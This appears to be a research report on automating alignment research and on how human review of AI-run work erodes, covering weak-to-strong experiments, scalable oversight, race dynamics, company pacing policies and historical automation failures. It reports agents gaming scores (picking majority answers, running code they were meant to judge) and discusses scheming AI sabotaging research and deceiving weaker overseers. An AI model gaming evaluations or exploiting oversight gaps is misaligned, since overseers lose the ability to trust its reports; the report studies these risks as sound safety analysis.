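The test was also possible only because the bugs had eventually caused incidents, which gave Anthropic a list of faults to look for. Nobody has a similar list of hidden aims that earlier checks missed. Companies can create one by deliberately training flawed models, but testing AI reviewers on those models shows only whether they find the kinds of flaw the companies thought to create.

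### Agents that do alignment research

AI might contribute more by inventing better methods of supervision. Claude agents tried to do this in the experiment where they recovered 97% of a performance gap and two people recovered 23%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model teach a model about eight times its size. The small model represents people, and the large one represents a future AI more capable than they are. The problem is to train the large model on the small model's answers without passing on the small model's mistakes.

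The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

"Best possible" means the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy were 80%, the agents' result would correspond to a student that was right 79.4% of the time, and the human result to 64.6%.

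Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this for five days. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight to give each training example, and they shared their findings on a forum. Without different starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The comparison with people favored the agents. The two researchers only adjusted four known methods, while the agents could submit any number of answers for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test more like practice material.

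The researchers therefore tested the methods in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method still recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, about twice the human result on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers applied one of the leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This was a weak test because it covered only one idea and scored it in a simple way, but it gives no support for using the methods on models trained at that scale.

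The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to close the loopholes. People caught and disqualified the cheating entries, so the experiment depended on human checking even though its result had a numerical score.

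Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. This supports the view that a small human staff could oversee a lot of automated research. However, Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only for results will eventually produce ideas that are much harder to verify, and they suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable.

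### A weaker model that aligned a stronger one

The later study by Chen and colleagues partly answers the doubt about full-scale models. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on which of ten alignment failures they worked on. On deception they closed 85% on average. Six experienced researchers proposed methods that closed 20% on average, though they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those they had practised on.

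Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

This is the most encouraging result so far for automated alignment research, because the weaker model did useful work on a stronger one at full scale. But scores of 65% and 72% mean only that the two versions did about equally well on the chosen benchmarks. Anthropic's normal training also has to handle problems those benchmarks leave out, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

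In both experiments, agents were very good at raising a score that people had chosen. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. If so, automation will leave people with less routine work, but more will depend on the work that remains, including the choice of what to measure. If people choose the wrong measure, many agents can score very well on it without making any model safer.

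### Judging the work and judging whoever produced it

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate research done by AI. Output-focused evaluation examines the research itself. A person can read a paper and check its reasoning, perhaps with AI assistants that point out errors or argue for opposite conclusions. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they aim to let people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. How far these methods can go is an open question. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that they would let average online crowd workers judge new research in string theory.

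Process-focused evaluation means judging whether the system that produced the research deserves trust. People can study how it behaves on problems where they know the answers, examine its internals, and work out whether it will behave the same way on problems where they don't. Similarly, a cook who can't feel the difference between 180 and 200 degrees can trust an oven thermometer after checking it in boiling water.

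Unlike a thermometer, a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it, so process-focused evaluation suffers most from evaluation awareness. People will also need this kind of evaluation most if research becomes too difficult for them to judge directly. In practice, most evaluation combines it with direct judgment of the research, and each can expose mistakes in the other. If an agent with an excellent record produces a paper full of errors, people have reason to doubt how they compiled the record.

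A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, would make both kinds harder. It could put errors into its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this problem, detect it, or get useful research even from a scheming system, but he calls the last option "quite scary". That option would depend heavily on output-focused evaluation, since developers could no longer trust the process that produced the work.

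Carlsmith also points out that people could evaluate automated research while it continues, and intervene only when they find a problem. That would avoid much of the delay that gives companies a reason to drop review, but agents would already have built on a flawed result by the time somebody noticed the flaw.

### Biased judges and stronger opponents

AI judges have weaknesses of their own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of whether models can do its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% by November, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, models struggled to pick out the key findings.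 They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Such a preference could lead an AI judge to choose the wrong safety analysis when it compares an agent's with a person's. AI judges don't always show this bias. In Anthropic's test of who picked the better next step, a Claude judge sided with the human researcher about 80% of the time when the researcher's move was already strong. To measure the bias, companies need only some pairs of human and AI work whose quality they already know.

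A checker can also be less capable than the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to deceive it. They measured capability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. With a 400-point gap in general capability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% when the overseer had to find malicious code, and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

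These games are simplified, and a real overseer would have advantages, such as control of the other system's computer and as many attempts as it wanted. Still, the differences between the games show that the method of oversight can matter as much as the size of the gap, so better methods could make up for some of an overseer's weakness.

### Building trust in small steps

Using AI to check AI looks circular. To trust a model's evaluation of its successor, people need to know that the model is honest and competent. If another AI system established that, they need to know the same about that system. Small-scale examples of this circularity already exist. Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, and Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

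The usual reply is that people can build trust gradually. They start with a model weak enough to check thoroughly and use it to help check a slightly stronger one. Once they are satisfied with the second model, it helps them check a third, so they never have to trust a system far beyond what they have already verified. If the checker is also too weak to deceive them unnoticed, they can rely on its limits as well as its aims. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was something like one of these steps, although Sonnet 5 trained the stronger model rather than finding out what its aims were.

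This answers the objection of circularity in principle, since the chain begins with people and not with an AI system that checks itself. In practice, every step has to succeed, so the result depends on how reliable each one is. The success rates above come from a study by Engels and colleagues, which also examined this kind of chain. If one large step had a 50% chance of success, replacing it with five steps that each had a 90% chance would raise the overall chance to 59%. But if each had only an 80% chance, the overall chance would fall to 33%.

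That calculation treats any failure as final, which may be too pessimistic. People could discover a mistake later and go back to the last model they trusted. They would be more likely to do this if some checks came from outside the chain, for example from models from another company, proof checkers for the parts with exact specifications, or the planted-sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose.

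Small steps also take time. Suppose a company needs two months to establish that each new model can be trusted as a checker. It can keep up if a better model is ready every four months, but if one is ready every month, it must either wait or skip steps, and skipping steps widens the capability gap that makes oversight fail. AI could shorten the two months by running more tests, but it can't shorten the time people need to satisfy themselves that the results mean what they seem to. Some companies have been willing to wait. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents.

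## Competition and the removal of human approval

A company that stops to check its models risks less if no rival is about to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

### The race model

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

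A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε faces two effects:

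- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/µ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and a disaster would now be more likely in that case. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. With µ = 1, two fully hostile teams each take half of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but with µ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

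| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both increase the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. Full hostility means *e* = 1, so a fully hostile leader with a lead of 0.2 takes only a fifth of full precautions.

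Extra teams increase the risk except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

### Applying the model to human approval

For automated research, *s* could be the share of AI-run work that people must approve before the company builds on it. Chips, staff and the quality of the company's AI would all count towards *c*.

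µ measures how much differences in capability matter compared with the speed a team gains by cutting precautions. As AI gets faster, dropping human review saves a larger share of a project's time, which has the same effect as lowering µ. If µ falls from 2 to 1, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities go from full precautions to half, and the risk goes from zero to 50%. So automation could make a race more dangerous even if the number of companies and their hostility stay the same.

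This result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the winner takes everything, whereas real AI companies overtake each other and several can make money at once. Another is that precautions only slow a team down, although review that catches a bug before a long training run can save time. A third is that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. A company that wrongly believes its AI reviewers are as good as people would remove human approval even without a rival, because it wouldn't think it was giving up any safety.

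In the model, the teams also can't make binding agreements, and no government regulates them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. The model shows how competition could erode human approval, but evidence that this happens has to come from companies' behavior.

### What companies have done, and why

The best-documented cuts to human approval had stated reasons other than competition. The Claude Code team began letting some changes through without human approval because there was too much code to read. The ordinary software company that He and colleagues studied let human review decline after setting a target for output.

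Anthropic did mention competitors when it withdrew a bigger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development if its models were about to reach a new capability level and it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but it replaced that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

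Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it wants to prepare for it. The company therefore changed its policy because of competition it expected. An employee notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

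Under Anthropic's new policy, some precautions depend on the company's lead, much as they do in the race model. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong protections, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. It makes no such promise if a close competitor lacks strong protections, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

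People still approve the largest decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. But approving a report is not the same as approving the research behind it. Reports come out every three to six months. At October's rate of over 30,000 merged changes a day, Anthropic would merge at least 2.7 million changes between reports, though many of those are for products, not research.

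### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning that the pace had doubled. Models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

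Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that outsiders can't assess the forecasts behind this decision, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious projects to improve its security against the best-equipped attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles
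- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying its internals, and test whether its auditing methods work
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside party.

None of this requires people to read any particular share of the research. Anthropic calls the second item "eyes on everything", but AI does most of the reviewing. People could at least use the logs to investigate later, and would presumably follow up on what the AI flagged. But the plan relies heavily on AI reviewers, which may share blind spots with the agents they monitor.

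Anthropic mentions code review in its recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't specify that people should do it. It also warns there that AI may by then be producing much of the evidence about risk and could manipulate it. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. Zinner reports that Anthropic also warns investors in the November filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

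The threshold also isn't designed to detect a loss of human oversight. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. AI could therefore take over much more of the research, and people could read much less of it, without the pace of progress doubling.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

In June, Anthropic argued that one company could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. A pause by one company would change which company led without giving society a better way to decide what to do next.

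A joint pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic notes that countries have built verification systems for other technologies, but that doing so took decades. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

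The race model only partly supports Anthropic's view that pausing alone would achieve little. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a pause by a team that was going to lose anyway achieves nothing. But a team with a long lead can slow down, still win, and make the outcome safer. How much a company could achieve by pausing alone therefore depends on how far ahead it is. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that pausing alone would achieve little.

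In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026), partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This concern corresponds to high enmity in the race model. He wants companies to slow down rather than pause. In the original *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he argued that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

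In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to solve alignment.

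Willison (2026) quotes a simpler proposal by Jeremy Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it for that. Howard says that by definition the frontier then wouldn't advance. But a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and put the rival in the lead.

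### Pressure in the other direction

Several developments since September push companies towards more caution, but none of them requires people to review AI-run research.

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators comes closest. These are outside experts who work inside an AI company, which Anthropic has begun to allow. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models, but there would be far too few of them to review much of the research.

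The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require human approval for some research, but a company can have a safety team and an auditor without anyone reading most of its agents' work.

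On 30 November, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait gives people time to check the new model but doesn't require anyone to, and older models can continue the research. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

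Anthropic has gone further. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share prospectus that, apart from embedded evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless AI built its own successors. Anthropic's willingness to delay anyway is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument.

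On the same day, OpenAI proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on these limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

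Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text, and can teach reward hacking. The exchange is about limiting how capable models become, and a company could stay under any such limit while people read none of its research.

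Faulty work also costs companies money. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth with a period when its models worked less well in practice. But customers punish only the faults they notice, and a company losing customers might check its work more carefully or rush out a better model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

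Amodei thinks caution can be a competitive advantage. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, precautions can attract talented staff and so raise a team's capability, an effect the race model leaves out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but worries that some candidates may cite a practice just to show that they fit in. He also argues that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic encourages others to race too.

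### How much of the pressure is observed

There is direct evidence that companies consider competition when deciding how cautious to be. Anthropic does so openly in its safety policy. But competition's effect on human approval of research is mostly inferred. No major AI company appears to have said publicly that competition from a rival led it to stop requiring people to approve research.

Companies might not admit this, and the volume of work depends partly on competition. A company with too much code to read could produce less of it, as arXiv did when it limited submissions, and fear of rivals is one reason not to. But the software company in the study by He and colleagues wasn't in a race to build powerful AI, and it also chose higher output over full review because it wanted more productivity. An agreement that ended the race between AI companies might therefore slow the loss of human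 review without reversing it.

Embedded evaluators could help determine whether competition or the volume of work is reducing human review. If the share of changes that people read drops soon after a rival releases a better model, and output hasn't grown, competition is probably responsible. If the share falls steadily as output grows, regardless of what rivals do, the volume of work is the more likely cause.

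## Earlier cases of automation outrunning understanding

Factories, airlines and stock markets automated work decades before AI companies did, and they also had to decide how people should supervise the machines. Some of the resulting systems led to disasters, while others are so reliable that hardly anyone thinks about them.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

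Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like a beginner, turning a control too far and then overcorrecting. She may also have lost track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over only when something has gone wrong.

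Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. The software company that He and colleagues studied may face the same problem when new developers join.

Watching an automated system is difficult too. Studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than an operator can, using more information, the operator can't check them as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

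A 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues measured how often people catch faults that an automatic system misses. Volunteers did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while the system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They had little trouble when monitoring the engines was their only task.

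Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. People also show automation bias, meaning they overlook problems an automatic aid doesn't flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. All of this can happen without laziness, because someone with three tasks, one of which nearly always goes well, has good reason to concentrate on the other two.

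Automation can also help people think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned more with the autopilot on, apparently because they did not also have to fly by hand. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers are wrong to treat human variability only as a weakness, because procedures and automation would rarely work without people's ability to adapt.

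Bainbridge advised that a machine should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure would happen too fast for people to respond and no automatic response is reliable enough, she argued that nobody should build the system unless they can accept the consequences of failure. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she recommended that the computer use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office workers who supervise AI agents.

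### Knight Capital: a missed server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, software that it had stopped using nine years earlier made millions of unwanted trades, which cost it over $460 million. The SEC, the main American financial regulator, describes the sequence in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

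1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to exchanges. The function relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
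3. On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop.
5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

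In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Senior staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and each minute before it stopped sending orders cost about $10 million on average. The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

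Automation made the mistake expensive, but the SEC's findings point mainly to bad management. A second technician could have spotted the missed server. Software that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it would probably have caught 212 orders turning into millions. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system used test data in live trading, and it had fixed little beyond that problem. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

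### The flash crash: programs reacting to programs

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when they dropped more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by two US financial regulators, the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348.

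*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes a market in which bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous and buyers were becoming scarce. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures worth over $4 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of trading volume, regardless of price.

According to Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, this went wrong because high-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. These trades increased the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

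At 9% of volume, the program would finish once the market had traded roughly 833,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the same research, gives a volume of about 2.4 million contracts for a day earlier that week, so the sale would normally have taken about a third of a day's trading. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, counted about 1.6 million contracts in the hour around the crash, and at that rate the program needed only about half an hour.

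Each program could follow its instructions and still contribute to the crash. People hadn't understood how the programs would affect each other. Kyle calculates that the high-speed firms held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash.

The exchange's computers automatically paused futures trading for five seconds when they detected that pending orders would move the price too far. The pause stopped the fall, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. No person could have decided to pause trading in time. Individual shares lacked such a coordinated safeguard. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, but orders moved to other exchanges. According to CME Group, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent while futures were already rising. Nasdaq, another exchange, announced that it would cancel all trades more than 60% away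 from the market price.

Most of the blame for the Flash Crash belongs to the design of a selling program that ignored prices and of a market whose safeguards didn't work together. Chilton saw no single culprit, and SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* lists illegal market manipulation as another cause. Exchanges later strengthened their automatic halts, which stopped trading across the whole market four times in March 2020, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes.

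### Air France 447: no way to pause

A stock exchange can pause for five seconds, but an aircraft in flight can't. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

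| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Ice has probably blocked the speed sensors. The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft loses its automatic protection against stalling. |
| About 0:20 | The copilot at the controls has raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft is climbing. |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins. He applies full thrust and continues to raise the nose. |
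| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The crew never recognised the stall. The original fault was brief, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft was already stalling by then.

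The BEA thinks the copilot may have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall. Its computers normally make a stall nearly impossible, but he may not have realised that this protection had gone. The cockpit's design then made things worse, because the stall warning stopped when the aircraft had slowed so much that its speed readings became invalid. When he later lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

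Both copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Pilots also got no practice flying by hand at cruising altitude. This is close to what Bainbridge described, because the automation gave control back to people when flying was hardest and they had the least practice.

Responsibility is still in dispute. The BEA, which doesn't assign blame, identified mistakes by the crew but also made 41 recommendations on areas including training, cockpit design and official oversight of airlines. A court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). In May 2026, an appeal court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Newsday (2026) reports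 that both will appeal, and Airbus (2026) says the ruling contradicts the conclusions of investigating judges who dismissed the case in 2019. The BEA's evidence suggests that a brief fault led to a fatal crash because of poor training and confusing design.

### Compilers: wrong answers that are easy to find

Programmers have good reason to trust compiled code without reading it, although compilers have bugs. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah described three years of running randomly generated C programs through different compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

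Testers could find these bugs by compiling the same valid source code with two compilers and comparing what the resulting programs did. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so testers didn't need to read the machine code or know the right answers. Developers could then fix the bug, and until they did, programmers could often avoid it by using another version of the compiler. Compilers also have a huge number of users, who report problems that tests miss.

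Compilers provide a precedent for a hidden flaw that passes from one generation to the next. Programmers use an existing compiler to build each new one. In 1984, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed that a back door hidden in a compiler could copy itself into every later version, even though the source code looked clean.

David Wheeler later demonstrated a defence. Programmers build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare the final program with the suspect compiler bit for bit. If the second compiler is trustworthy and the build process always gives the same output, any difference reveals tampering. AI developers have no equivalent check, because generating the training data with another company's model would produce a different new model even if both older models were trustworthy.

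### Chip design: proof before manufacture

Chip designers also depend on output that nobody reads in full. Engineers write a description of what a chip should do at each tick of its clock, and software translates this into a network of simple logic circuits. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors, so people can't inspect them all. They can't test every input either. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all would take more than ten trillion years at a billion billion tests a second.

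Engineers therefore use an equivalence checker. It divides the original description and the finished network into matching pieces, then proves that each pair gives the same output for every input. This confirms that the software translated the description correctly, though the description itself could still be wrong.

In 1994, a mathematician studying prime numbers noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, because five entries were missing from a table built into the chip. The flaw cost Intel about $475 million, slightly more than Knight lost. Chipmakers can't fix a manufactured chip as easily as programmers can fix code, so they do much more checking before manufacture. After the Pentium flaw, Intel relied more on mathematical proof to check its arithmetic circuits.

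### Comparing the cases

| Case | Exact specification? | Time to respond | Could people undo errors? | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes, for the size of each customer's order | 45 minutes, with losses growing throughout | Only at great cost | Nobody checked the installation, and no software compared orders in with orders out |
| Flash crash | For each program, but not for how they interacted | Seconds to minutes | Partly, since prices recovered and exchanges could cancel trades | An automatic pause for futures, but no coordinated one for shares |
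| Air France 447 | Procedures existed, but the crew had to recognise the problem | Under five minutes | Only before the stall became too deep | Two other pilots, who were also confused |
| Compilers | Yes, for most valid programs | Usually days or longer | Usually, by recompiling | Other compilers, tests and many users |
| Chip design | Yes, for translation into circuits | Months before manufacture | Cheaply before manufacture, expensively afterwards | Equivalence checkers and test chips |
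| Alignment verification | No | Weeks or months at present, less in a fast takeoff | Yes, unless the model has escaped control | Often AI reviewers built from the same model |

Knight's row shows that an exact specification isn't enough. Everyone knew the system shouldn't buy more shares than a customer had ordered, but no program enforced this. Compilers and chips are reliable partly because engineers have spent decades turning specifications into tests and proofs that they actually use.

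### Which features AI research shares

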